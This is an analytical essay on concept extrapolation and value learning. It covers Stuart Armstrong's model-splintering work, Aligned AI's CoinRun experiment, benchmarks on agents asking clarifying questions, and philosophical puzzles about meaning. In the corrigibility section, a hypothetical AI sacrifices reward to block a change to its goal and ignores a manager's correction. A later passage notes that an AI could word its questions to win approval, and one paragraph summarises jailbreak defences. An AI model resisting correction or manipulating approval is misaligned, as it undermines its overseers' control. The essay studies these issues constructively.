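Language-model agents often get ambiguous instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding-agent configurations on 69 task families, based on real incidents in running software systems. It varied how clearly the instructions stated the intention and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the correct safe action the same. When the target was unclear, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour, although an agent that weighed the value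 of a human's answer should become more careful as the stakes rise.

In other benchmarks, the agent is told to ask questions, so they measure how well it asks rather than whether it would ask unprompted. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client. One copy of it then wrote the software without further help, while another answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, scored 87.5% on the questions, and its software passed every test on 67 projects. Across the models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89. Understanding the client may lead to better software, or stronger models may simply be better at both.

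An agent can also ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can probably answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

In these tests, the information the agent lacks usually already exists. SWE-Clar's simulated client has a complete list of requirements, and a second model checks its replies before the agent sees them. *ClarEval* (2026) creates ambiguous tasks by removing details from clear ones or making their wording vague, so the original task contains the answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when the client hasn't decided what they want.

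### When the person's concept has split too

Armstrong distinguishes two cases. In one, the person has a clear preference that the training data didn't convey. The factory manager wants palladium in the rube bin, and can say so as soon as the AI asks about an ordinary-looking blegg that contains it. In the other, the person's own concept has splintered. Someone who wants people to be happy may have no view on whether a person who can't form new memories can be truly happy until someone asks.

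The information-gain formula can't distinguish these cases, because it assumes that every answer reflects a true reward. If the person makes up an answer on the spot, the AI will still treat it as evidence of an existing preference and become more confident. This may not matter in a factory, where the manager has the authority to decide what counts as a rube, but it matters more if one improvised answer determines how a powerful AI treats everyone with amnesia.

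A person's answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. On AXRP, Armstrong said that people have conflicting feelings about equality, and that almost any behaviour can be made to seem right or wrong on grounds of equality, depending on how the story is told. An AI that words its own questions could therefore determine the answers. If it gets more reward when people approve of an easy plan, it has a reason to describe that plan in whatever way wins approval, which it could do without saying anything false.

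One improvement is to let people say they can't decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) modelled people who had to choose between two options even when they were undecided. A rule learned from their choices lost between 17% and 39% of the available range of utility on its worst decision, depending on how undecided people settled on an answer. Learners that used indecision approached the correct rule much faster. Adding information about whether the person was indifferent or conflicted made almost no difference.

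This helps an AI avoid mistaking a guess for a preference, but the AI still has to act. Whether an undecided preference has a right answer is a separate question.

### Questions that people cannot understand

A person may also be unable to understand the choice. Vincent Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares asking people about a very advanced AI's decisions to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner or go to the park first, but not on the move. Even after moving, it would understand little of what had happened, let alone what the alternative would have been.

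The last point also undermines the common fallback of acting first and then asking people how they feel about the result. Someone who seems content after the AI has reorganised the economy may not know what they missed.

People have an advantage over the dog, since an AI can explain its options to them. But the harder the choice is to understand, the more the explanation has to leave out, and the more the answer depends on what the AI decides to include. A considerate owner can still take the dog's interests into account without asking it about the move, by extrapolating from what it likes at home and how it copes with heat, long journeys and small flats.

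### Why Armstrong calls asking a stopgap

Armstrong said on AXRP that many people wrongly think concept extrapolation relies on human feedback to choose between candidate extrapolations. He called asking a human a "practical stopgap" for systems much less intelligent than people, and said it would ultimately not work. One alternative is to generalise human feedback in an idealised way, perhaps guided by what people themselves would count as an improvement. Others include acting conservatively and using people's preferences about how their preferences should change.

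One objection is that idealising feedback means extrapolating another concept. Armstrong accepts this, calling idealised feedback "itself a form of extrapolation". An AI might try to predict what someone would say about amnesia and happiness if they were better informed. But "better informed" can splinter in the same way as "happy", because the person could learn more by reading medical research, spending a year with patients, or somehow experiencing amnesia themselves, and each could lead to a different answer.

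The method could still make progress if "better informed" is easier to extend than "happy". People already have some practice applying the first concept, for example when they reconsider a decision after learning more, or when doctors explain an operation before asking for consent. However, these examples involve modest gains in knowledge, and it is unclear how far the concept extends beyond them.

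Any way of choosing also depends on having the right candidate on the list, which Armstrong considers one of the bigger challenges.

### How this differs from corrigibility

A corrigible AI lets people correct it, including by changing its goals. Armstrong sees corrigibility as closely related to concept extrapolation because it is itself an extrapolated concept, extending the idea of a well-intentioned assistant from humans to AI systems far more capable than any human. But he says many approaches to corrigibility replace the AI's utility function with a new one, whereas concept extrapolation gives the AI a process for extending its values as its model of the world changes. In retrospect, the result should resemble ordinary Bayesian learning about what the values were.

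Suppose the factory's AI counts only red things and expects the manager to make it count smooth things instead. By its current reward, the change would reduce its score from 20 to 0, so the AI would give up almost 20 points to prevent the change. Armstrong's earlier work on "indifference" tried to remove this kind of incentive. An AI that considers both rewards equally likely has no such incentive to begin with, and would give up almost 8 points to hear the manager's answer.

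But an AI that listens only because answers are informative will stop listening once it is confident. In the earlier example, an AI that was 90% sure of redness had no reason to ask a manager whose answers were 80% reliable. For the same reason, if the manager ran onto the factory floor and shouted "smooth", it would carry on making red cubes. That is reasonable if its 90% confidence is justified. But if it has left the right concept out of its candidates or misjudged the manager's reliability, it will ignore the correction it needs. In that case, a corrigible AI would be safer.

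## Aligned AI's research programme and its CoinRun result

Before writing about model splintering, Armstrong worked on how an AI could learn what a person wants. His 2019 research agenda aimed to produce a utility function that adequately summed up one person's preferences at one moment. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the agenda, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences and people supply the right assumptions.

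The AI needs those assumptions because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. A person who loses at chess may have played badly or wanted to lose. Armstrong therefore proposed looking for preferences in people's mental models. A "partial preference" compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The agenda sorted these into categories, including preferences about one's own identity and meta-preferences, and then combined them. A meta-preference, such as wanting a simple moral system, could change how much the others counted. Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other methods.

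Before the AI could combine partial preferences, it had to extend each one to every possible world. Armstrong suggested that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. A commenter disagreed, arguing that someone may value positive conscious experiences without having any way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong accepted that machine learning could not yet do it.

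The work on splintering that began in 2020 deals with this missing step. The approach also needs less information about people, since a system can extend a feature such as "smiling" from one model to another without a theory of human psychology. Armstrong used this point to distinguish value extrapolation from coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates a person and derives values from the result, while Armstrong's starts from the concepts. Starting from concepts made the idea much easier to test, because researchers could begin with pictures.

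### The company

According to Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, a profile for the business magazine Fortune, Gorman met Armstrong at his talk on the difficulty of inferring what people want from their behaviour. While they were working together, Gorman sometimes asked how alignment research would get into the AI systems that companies were building. Armstrong answered that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar developers would include it. Gorman then asked about everybody else, and later described Aligned AI as their answer.

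*Aligned AI*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the company as a benefit corporation that launched in February 2022. Armstrong said in an online Q&A the following month that its goal was to develop scalable solutions to the alignment problem and distribute them to the developers of powerful AI. The founders believed that solving value extrapolation was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". They planned to start by selling alignment as a service for more limited systems, reasoning that businesses would pay for algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations and that ask for guidance in ambiguous ones.

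Some readers asked what had changed, including one who had followed Armstrong's work for years and couldn't tell from the announcement whether it was based on a new discovery. Armstrong replied that the problem was central to alignment, so progress on it would not be wasted, and that the founders had already developed some of the key concepts.

Another reader asked how the company would know it had succeeded. Armstrong compared this to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know it had solved the Moon landing. Engineers could test many parts of the mission separately and rely on theory for the rest. For value extrapolation, the evidence would include good results in situations that people can test completely, theoretical arguments about extreme situations, failed attempts to break the method, and inspection of the AI's internal workings. The reader thought the field was aiming for most of these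 anyway, and Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel.

### From pictures to agents

On AXRP in 2022, Armstrong explained why the company had begun with image classification, which has little to do with its ultimate aim. He said the theory seemed complete enough to try in practice, and the results could then be used to improve it. The founders had considered starting with CoinRun, but images looked easier and had possible commercial uses. HappyFaces came out of this stage. Armstrong said that relatively standard gradient descent had turned out to be enough to produce the candidates, which had not been clear beforehand.

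The second stage was to extend the methods to agents, and its main published result is the 2023 CoinRun experiment. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously applied diversification to reinforcement learning. In the longer term, Armstrong hoped to learn which ways of extrapolating fail, and perhaps to prove theorems about when they do.

### The CoinRun experiment

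Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had, on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right. They tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. A level ended when the agent hit an obstacle or reached 1,000 time steps, and the test levels gave no rewards.

For comparison, they used a baseline that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. It had learned nothing about coins, but still got more than half of them because many were in its path. The other two agents used the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

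| Agent | Human input after training | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | None | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE | One choice between two images | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's small advantage over the baseline doesn't show that it was looking for coins, since it had also learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

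The ACE agent learned in several steps:

1. It trained on the original levels, which gave it examples of situations with and without a reward. Each example consisted of the last two images from the game, because a single image doesn't show how the agent is moving. A bar at the top of the image recorded the agent's action as a shade of grey.
2. It explored 50 of the new levels, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
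3. ACE compared these images with the original examples and produced two candidate rewards. R₀ rewarded getting to the right and R₁ rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and picked the one that showed success.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

The prudent agent skipped the fourth step and maximised the average of R₀ and R₁. It improved on the standard agent by 6.29 points. The agent that knew which candidate was right improved on the prudent agent by another 6.28, so about half of the total improvement required no human input.

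An agent can often get the coin and still reach the end, but the two candidates conflict when the coin is dangerous to reach. Suppose the agent is close to the end of the level and the coin is on a ledge behind it. Going back has a 40% chance of success and otherwise kills the agent. An agent that values only the coin should go back, because reaching the end without it earns nothing. For the prudent agent, going straight to the end is worth 0.5, while going back gives it a 40% chance of getting both rewards, which is worth 0.4, so it should leave the coin behind. Cases like this may explain part of the difference between the two ACE agents.

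### How strong the result is

The improvement is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test levels, since with 50,000 levels the standard error of each score is only about 0.2 percentage points. But Armstrong and colleagues give only one score per agent and don't report how much scores vary between training runs. Agents trained in the same way can behave differently, so the standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the improvement.

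It is also hard to judge the 71.70% score without knowing how well an agent could do if it had learned the right goal from the start, since some coins may be very difficult to reach. An agent trained with coins in random places would have given a realistic upper limit, but the paper doesn't include one. If such an agent scored 75%, ACE would have closed 79% of the gap between it and the standard agent, but only 35% if it scored 95%. The ACE agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's title is too strong in describing goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun as solved.

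Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised on the new kind of level. Its 100,000 extra time steps were few compared with the standard agent's 200 million, but some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the new levels. A useful control would have been a standard agent given the same extra practice with R₀ as its reward. If that agent had stayed at about 59%, the improvement would clearly have come from the new goal.

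Two levels give some direct evidence that the goal changed. In the level where the standard agent got stuck against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed at the left, apparently because of monsters further on, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin in front of the monsters. But these are individual examples, and it would be more informative to know how often each agent turned back for a coin it had passed, since the baseline could never do this deliberately.

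The best case for ACE is that it needed little information about the new levels. Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, which would be 2,000 levels out of 100,000, all with rewards. ACE found the right candidate using one human choice and 50 levels without rewards. The comparison isn't exact, because 2% may have been more than necessary and ACE's later practice covered at least another 100 levels. But designers often don't have rewards in the right situations.

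One choice was enough because ACE had produced only two candidates, one of which was correct. With eight candidates, the person would have had to provide three bits of information. Langosco and colleagues found that one part of their CoinRun agent had learned to move right and another to value the end wall, so even this game has at least three plausible goals, counting the coin. The person also has to recognise which goal an image represents, which is easy when the image shows a coin but could be much harder when a candidate depends on a feature people don't notice.

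### Whether ACE chose the goal itself

In a Fortune article about the result, Kahn (2023) describes ACE as forming two hypotheses about its objective, testing which one better accounts for the new data, and repeating the process until it finds an objective that fits. In the experiment that produced the 72% score, however, a person chose the objective. Armstrong and colleagues left it to "subsequent papers" to cover an agent that could choose for itself.

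It is also unclear how the test Kahn describes could have worked. The new levels provided no rewards, so "get to the right" and "get the coin" fitted everything the agent had observed equally well. More images from the same levels could show that the two goals differ, but not which one the designers meant, so the algorithm would need another reason to prefer one. Armstrong says the standard agent goes right because that is the simpler goal, so simplicity would probably favour the wrong one.

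When Armstrong announced the result online, he said the company had methods for choosing the best reward without human feedback and would describe them another time. The 2025 ACE paper by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues includes one such method, for detecting tampered measurements, but it relies on the candidates disagreeing in only one direction. In CoinRun they can disagree in both directions, because an agent can get the coin in the middle of a level or reach the end without the coin.

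Aligned AI's own press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, is closer to the paper but leaves out the human choice. It describes ACE as noticing the changes in the test levels and working out that it should go for the coin, "just as a human would". The prudent agent's score of 65% best matches this description.

Kahn also calls the standard agent's 59% the previous best result, about 4% better than random actions. But Aligned AI trained that agent for the comparison, and the baseline always moved right, which works much better in CoinRun than acting at random. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, although one of the earlier authors confirmed the new scoring method was reasonable.

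Armstrong told Kahn that ACE had made good progress with even half as many examples, and that the company wanted it to find the right objective the first time the data looked different. This matters for systems that, unlike an agent in a video game, can't safely make mistakes while they learn. Kahn gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

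### Later work on CoinRun

There seems to be no independent replication of the 2023 result. The paper doesn't give enough detail for one, because it calls ACE proprietary and omits the loss function and the structure of the network that produced the candidates. The 2025 paper publishes a loss function for ACE but tests it on classification tasks. This loss function suggests that the earlier version may have trained two reward predictors to agree on the original levels and disagree on some images from the new ones. Someone could now try this on CoinRun, although it might not be the same algorithm.

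Other researchers have mostly used CoinRun to study when an agent should ask for help. In the 2024 experiments by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, an agent handed control to an expert that had learned to find coins anywhere. The same group also reported that a simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking a long time worked better than sophisticated methods for detecting unusual situations. This rule would detect an agent stuck against the end wall, but only after it had passed the coin.

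These results can't be compared directly with ACE's 71.70%, because an agent that can call on an expert gets a correct action each time it asks, whereas the ACE agent got one piece of advice about its goal and then had to reach the coins by itself. A fair comparison would use the same levels and count how much human help each method needed. The expert that Trinh and colleagues trained would also have provided the upper limit that the ACE paper lacks.

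Armstrong has described ACE as model-agnostic, meaning it can be used with different kinds of AI system, and expected it to solve many of the other standard tests of goal misgeneralisation. One CoinRun result is modest evidence for these claims. It counts as a success on a small problem that people can test completely, which is one of the items on Armstrong's list of what would justify confidence in value extrapolation.

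### The company's other products

Aligned AI also used concept extrapolation in other work. In one demonstration, the labelled pictures showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. Colour is a much simpler feature than expression, but Armstrong reported that ACE separated the two features. A reader asked how it could do this without a lot of earlier training or knowledge of faces, a reasonable question because Armstrong had not yet published the method.

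Gorman saw possible uses for ACE in robotics and in moderating online content. For example, a robot that had learned to pick up a cup in a simulator should be able to pick up cups of other shapes in different light. According to Kahn, ACE had already done very well on a test of detecting toxic language, but he doesn't name the test or give a score. Armstrong thought ACE could make AI systems easier to interpret, because their builders could see what objective a system had learned. A language model might eventually put that objective into words.

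The company's tools for reducing bias are less clearly connected to concept extrapolation. EquitAI constrains language models to produce text without gender bias, and faAIr measures and ranks the gender bias of different models. Aligned AI said that the two tools had won a prize for mitigating algorithmic bias at the CogX festival in September 2023, but it did not say whether either used concept extrapolation, which does not seem necessary for measuring bias.

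The company has also worked on stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training. In 2022 it released an open-source tool for checking prompts. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, in which a language model repeatedly judges whether a prompt is dangerous or manipulative before another model can answer it. The method blocked more than 99% of the altered prompts in the paper's tests. Although the company has described jailbreaks as a symptom of misgeneralisation, the method is not a form of concept extrapolation, because it doesn't generate candidate meanings or look for places where they disagree.

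In August 2023, Lev-Ram reported that Gorman's team was building an alternative to OpenAI, a model that would learn concepts corresponding to human ones. Gorman said that the company had more sales enquiries than it could handle. The following month, Kahn reported that the company had raised $730,000 from early investors at a valuation of $24 million, and that Gorman said a patent for ACE was pending. That sum was very little for a company that hoped to compete with the largest AI developers, and its published research since then has used existing or small models.

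Aligned AI (2025) was still posting on Bluesky in November of that year, about OpenAI's spending commitments and a possible AI bubble. It is unclear what the company and its founders have been working on in 2026, or whether they still plan to build their own model.

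## Whether a concept has one correct extrapolation

In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues could count successes because they had already decided that the agent's goal was the coin. Nobody has made a similar decision about whether a person who can't form new memories can be truly happy. An AI that extends "happy" to such a person can be right or wrong only if something already makes one answer correct. The case for doubting that anything does has three premises:

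1. People's past use of a concept fits many different continuations.
2. Nothing in that past use selects one of them.
3. Nothing apart from past use could make one of them correct.

If all three premises are true, then whenever the continuations disagree about a new case, no answer is correct in advance. The last one is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Grue, quus and the giant cat

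Goodman's word "grue" supports premise 1. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, an emerald first examined after that date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The same evidence supports both predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox means that learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates we can project onto new cases from those we can't.

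It is hard to say what is wrong with "grue". Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, considers whether the fault is its reference to a time, the way people have to define it, or its unnaturalness. Goodman rejected the first explanation because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" be the same as "grue" with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

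Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein applies a similar trick to meaning, and it supports premise 2. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 in every other case. On that reading, the answer should have been 5. Every sum the person had done before fits quus. Any instructions they gave themselves consist of more words, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. Their disposition to answer 125 doesn't show that they ought to give that answer, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

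Friedrich Waismann's idea of "open texture" (1945) covers premises 2 and 3 together. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which we can reduce by adopting a sharper rule, such as calling a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can't do the same for "cat" because we don't know which strange cases will turn up.

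*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not satisfactorily separating semantic points from epistemic ones. The distinction matters here because being unable to tell whether the giant animal is a cat doesn't mean there is no answer.

Goodman's and Kripke's examples also differ from Waismann's in having one answer that is clearly right. Nobody thinks that 68 + 57 is 5, and the puzzle is to explain why 125 is right. In Waismann's cases, sensible people could choose either answer. Shapiro and Roberts quote an example from a dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" had a clear meaning until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the foetus and a third to raise the child. This difference matters for AI because Armstrong's restriction to natural refactorings excludes rules like "quus", but doesn't choose between the three ways of extending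 "mother", which are all natural.

### Which premise each reply denies

Someone who thinks the world has natural divisions will deny premise 3. On this view, words such as "gold" refer to whatever kind of thing people were dealing with when they used them, even if nobody yet knew what that kind was. Waismann imagined a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new sort of radiation. For someone with this view, whether the metal is gold depends only on whether its atoms have 79 protons, not on what anyone would have said in 1700.

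Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they point out some limits. It is unclear what determines whether a word is meant to pick out a natural kind. How we classify things also depends on our purpose, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist groups them with oranges. The view seems to help least with words like "mother", because producing an ovum, carrying a foetus and raising a child are all real relationships, and identifying them doesn't tell us which one to use.

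Simplicity is a reason to deny premise 2. If people were following the simplest rule that fits their past use, they were adding and not "quadding". But which rule is simplest depends on which words count as basic, as "grue" and "bleen" show. Kripke also objected that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone meant only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, which the sceptic denies.

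Goodman's own solution relied on shared practice. People have used "green" successfully in many past predictions, so it is "entrenched", while "grue" has no such record. This solution also denies premise 2, because the record is part of past use. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, finds that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to Goodman's solution, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it is inadequate. Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes more to the sceptic by accepting that no fact about a person makes "plus" their meaning. On his view, other people will still accept them as someone who can add if their answers agree with everyone else's.

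Both versions explain our confidence in "green" and 125, but neither helps much with "mother". That word is as entrenched as any, yet its past use doesn't single out one of the three women, and people may disagree about which to choose. The replies deal with strange continuations much better than with competing sensible ones. The more often real concepts have several sensible continuations, the more serious the remaining problem is.

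### From energy to happiness

Energy is a favourable case for the view that a concept has one correct extrapolation. In special relativity, the kinetic energy of an object moving at 60% of the speed of light is 0.25mc², where Newton's formula gives 0.18mc². At 300 metres per second, the two formulas agree to within one part in a trillion. The relativistic definition also preserves the main role of energy, since the total still stays the same when objects collide. No other quantity in the theory was a serious candidate to be called energy. However, on AXRP, Armstrong named energy in general relativity as a possible exception to the rule that concepts in physics extend cleanly. In an expanding universe, light loses energy as its wavelength stretches, and physicists have no generally accepted way to define a total energy that stays constant.

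The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing determined which of two relativistic quantities Newton's word "mass" had referred to. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity and that an object's mass is the same for every observer. No quantity in special relativity satisfies both principles. Relativistic mass, the total energy divided by c², satisfies the first, and rest mass satisfies the second.

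Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" had partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass. On his account, a Newtonian sentence about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false. "A brick has more mass than the feather lying beside it" is therefore true, but "speeding up an object leaves its mass unchanged" has no definite truth value, because it is true only of rest mass. Physicists later chose to use "mass" for rest mass, but it is hard to see how that choice could show what Newton had meant.

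The concept of temperature can be extended to mean either the physicist's quantity or the feeling of hot or cold, and the two can disagree sharply. Gas in the upper atmosphere can be hotter than 1,000°C but is so thin that it would not warm anyone's skin. The purpose of the concept usually determines which meaning to use. An AI controlling a furnace needs the physical quantity, while one that keeps a house comfortable needs something closer to the felt one. The instruction "keep the temperature right" would not by itself specify which was meant.

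Honour once covered integrity, reputation, fame, the privileges of rank, and chastity, and in some societies people regarded these as one thing. Someone who publicly confesses to an old fraud gains integrity but loses reputation. Many people today would say integrity was the part worth keeping, but they no longer care much about rank or chastity. A nobleman of an earlier century could have chosen differently without misunderstanding the word.

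Loyalties can break up in the same way. Armstrong's slides on *Generalised models* use the example of a Croatian who was a communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, with strong but underdefined preferences. These commitments came into conflict in the 1990s, and the person's earlier loyalty may not have determined which to give up. A list in the same slides, headed "Morality: past, present, and future", starts with honour being vital and ends with happiness being important, which suggests that the concept of happiness could break up next.

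There are already signs of this. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) points out that which countries rank as happiest depends on how researchers measure happiness. Scandinavian countries come first if people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if they report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries if they rate how meaningful their lives are. Yet everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

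Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happiness" from cases like these. She doesn't learn from them whether happiness means thinking well of one's life or feeling a lot of positive emotion. She will still have a view about whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, perhaps because of some accident in how she learned the word. Another child could learn from the same examples and reach the opposite view, and the two might never notice the difference. A reader suggested principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination of measures that captures the most variation. But as another reader replied, this can't show whether emotion or life satisfaction matters more.

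Armstrong said on AXRP that extrapolation is easy when the fundamental description of reality contains a concept and the older versions are approximations to it. In such cases "the extrapolation is already there". This has been true of physics surprisingly often. In Armstrong's view, human values are not fragments of a single well-defined utility function, so honour and happiness may have no such underlying concept to approximate.

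### Ethical theories at the extremes

Alexander's main subject is morality. Different ethical theories agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people judge a theory partly by whether it fits such cases. The theories diverge when someone follows them much further. In Alexander's deliberately absurd examples, utilitarianism leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious morality leads to people singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

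This divergence is worse than the one between measures of strength. The person with the strongest arm will have a strong grip, but rarely the strongest. If the two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, someone four standard deviations above average on one will be, on average, 3.6 above on the other. An AI that maximised the wrong measure would still achieve most of the right one. But the hymn singers would think a universe of blissful rats abominable, rather than second best.

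Alexander therefore prefers to compare ethical theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take either the Red Line or the Green Line. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. The same conflict can occur within one person, since someone whose morality amounts to "follow both lines" will find either destination repugnant.

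The comparison probably overstates how well theories agree on ordinary cases, since people already disagree about abortion and eating meat. It also leaves open whether one extrapolation is correct. Alexander says the problem arises only for ethical subjectivists, who think morality depends on our own conception of it. An ethical naturalist can simply do what is actually ethical. On either view, the example does show that agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence about extreme ones.

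### Filan's blockchain challenge

Filan's challenge on AXRP uses an implausible extrapolation, in which a person's preference for a high bank balance reverses when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. The person's behavior so far fits this as well as it fits an ordinary wish for money. Filan thinks the one correct extrapolation is that the person doesn't care about the blockchain. An AI that couldn't work this out wouldn't know, each time the blockchain grew, whether the person still wanted money.

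Designers couldn't solve the problem by telling the AI to ignore new features, because some of them matter enormously. Filan contrasted a longer blockchain with a world in which something had turned off everyone's consciousness. The AI has never seen either change, but it has to ignore the first and care about the second. Filan wondered whether this amounted to an impossibility result. Designers also couldn't show the AI a realistic example of a world with a longer blockchain, because creating one would mean solving difficult computational problems.

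Armstrong tried to narrow the problem by arguing that people want money for other reasons, so an AI could identify those reasons and treat the link between the bank account and the blockchain as a factual question. Filan replied that we also don't know how those deeper values change as the blockchain grows, so the same problem arises for them.

Armstrong also gave four answers to the challenge itself. One was that a real preference for a low balance should leave some trace in the person's behaviour, such as talking about cashing out on a certain date or saying that Bitcoin is evil. Looking for such signs is sensible for anyone who already expects values to stay the same unless something indicates a change. But the person's behaviour before the flip contains no direct evidence of what they will want afterwards, so the AI can treat the absence of such signs as evidence for a high balance only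 if it already regards that preference as the default. Some real changes also leave no trace beforehand, because the person has never thought about the situation that will cause them.

That default is simpler, since a preference that flips needs an extra clause. Armstrong didn't want to rely on this too much, and "grue" shows why. He also offered what he called a stronger version, that none of the many pieces of human values suddenly reverses for no reason, so it would be surprising if one did. But we have observed those pieces only at blockchain lengths that have already occurred, so each has a flipped counterpart that fits the same observations, and adding more values only repeats the problem.

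Another answer was that strange candidates cancel out, just as the chance that waving a mug causes a tsunami in three years cancels the chance that it prevents one. This works only if the candidates balance around the right value. Let X be the value of a high balance. The average of −X, X and 3X is X, as Armstrong would want, but the average of the equally symmetrical set −3X, −X and X is −X. Choosing X as the centre therefore assumes that X is the right value. Directly opposed candidates can also leave an AI with nothing to aim for, as an earlier section explained.

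Finally, Armstrong appealed to meta-preferences. If asked whether they would like their values to reverse once the blockchain reaches a certain length, people would tend to say no. This is probably the best of the four answers, because it uses information about what people want rather than just a general rule. But people would be replying before the reversal, so their replies are also consistent with a wish for stable values that lasts only until the blockchain reaches that length. Armstrong accepted that such replies count as evidence only "given some assumptions" about how people's statements connect with their values.

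Armstrong called the problem "exactly analogous" to the problem of induction, and this seems right. A physicist can't prove that emeralds won't turn out to be grue, and people don't hold that against physics. Designers could tell the AI that values don't reverse without a reason. Armstrong was willing to add this assumption by hand and then test it. In the blockchain case, the AI can also check directly by waiting until the blockchain passes the chosen length and asking whether the person still wants money.

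The phrase "without a reason" makes the rule hard to apply, because the AI has to tell which changes are reasons. For example, loss of consciousness is a good reason for an AI to value a person's future differently, but a longer blockchain isn't. An AI that could reliably make this distinction would already know most of what it was supposed to learn from the rule.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

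Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had already proved a related result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an AI that tries to infer what a person wants from the person's behaviour. They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. A planner and reward are compatible with the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, when p(R) = π.

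Any reward is compatible with any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. The table gives four explanations of why a factory manager always puts red furred cubes in the rube bin.

| How the manager plans | What the manager wants |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what they do |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what they do |
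| Does the same things whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Plans with a realistic mixture of skill and bias | What other people would say the manager wants |

Simplicity does not favour the realistic explanation, because the other three are simpler. Each requires only a description of the behaviour and a short instruction for turning it into a planner and a reward. The realistic explanation needs far more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

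Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic reward from its exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A person who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one who tries to avoid it but gets everything backwards, and describing the second takes only two extra minus signs.

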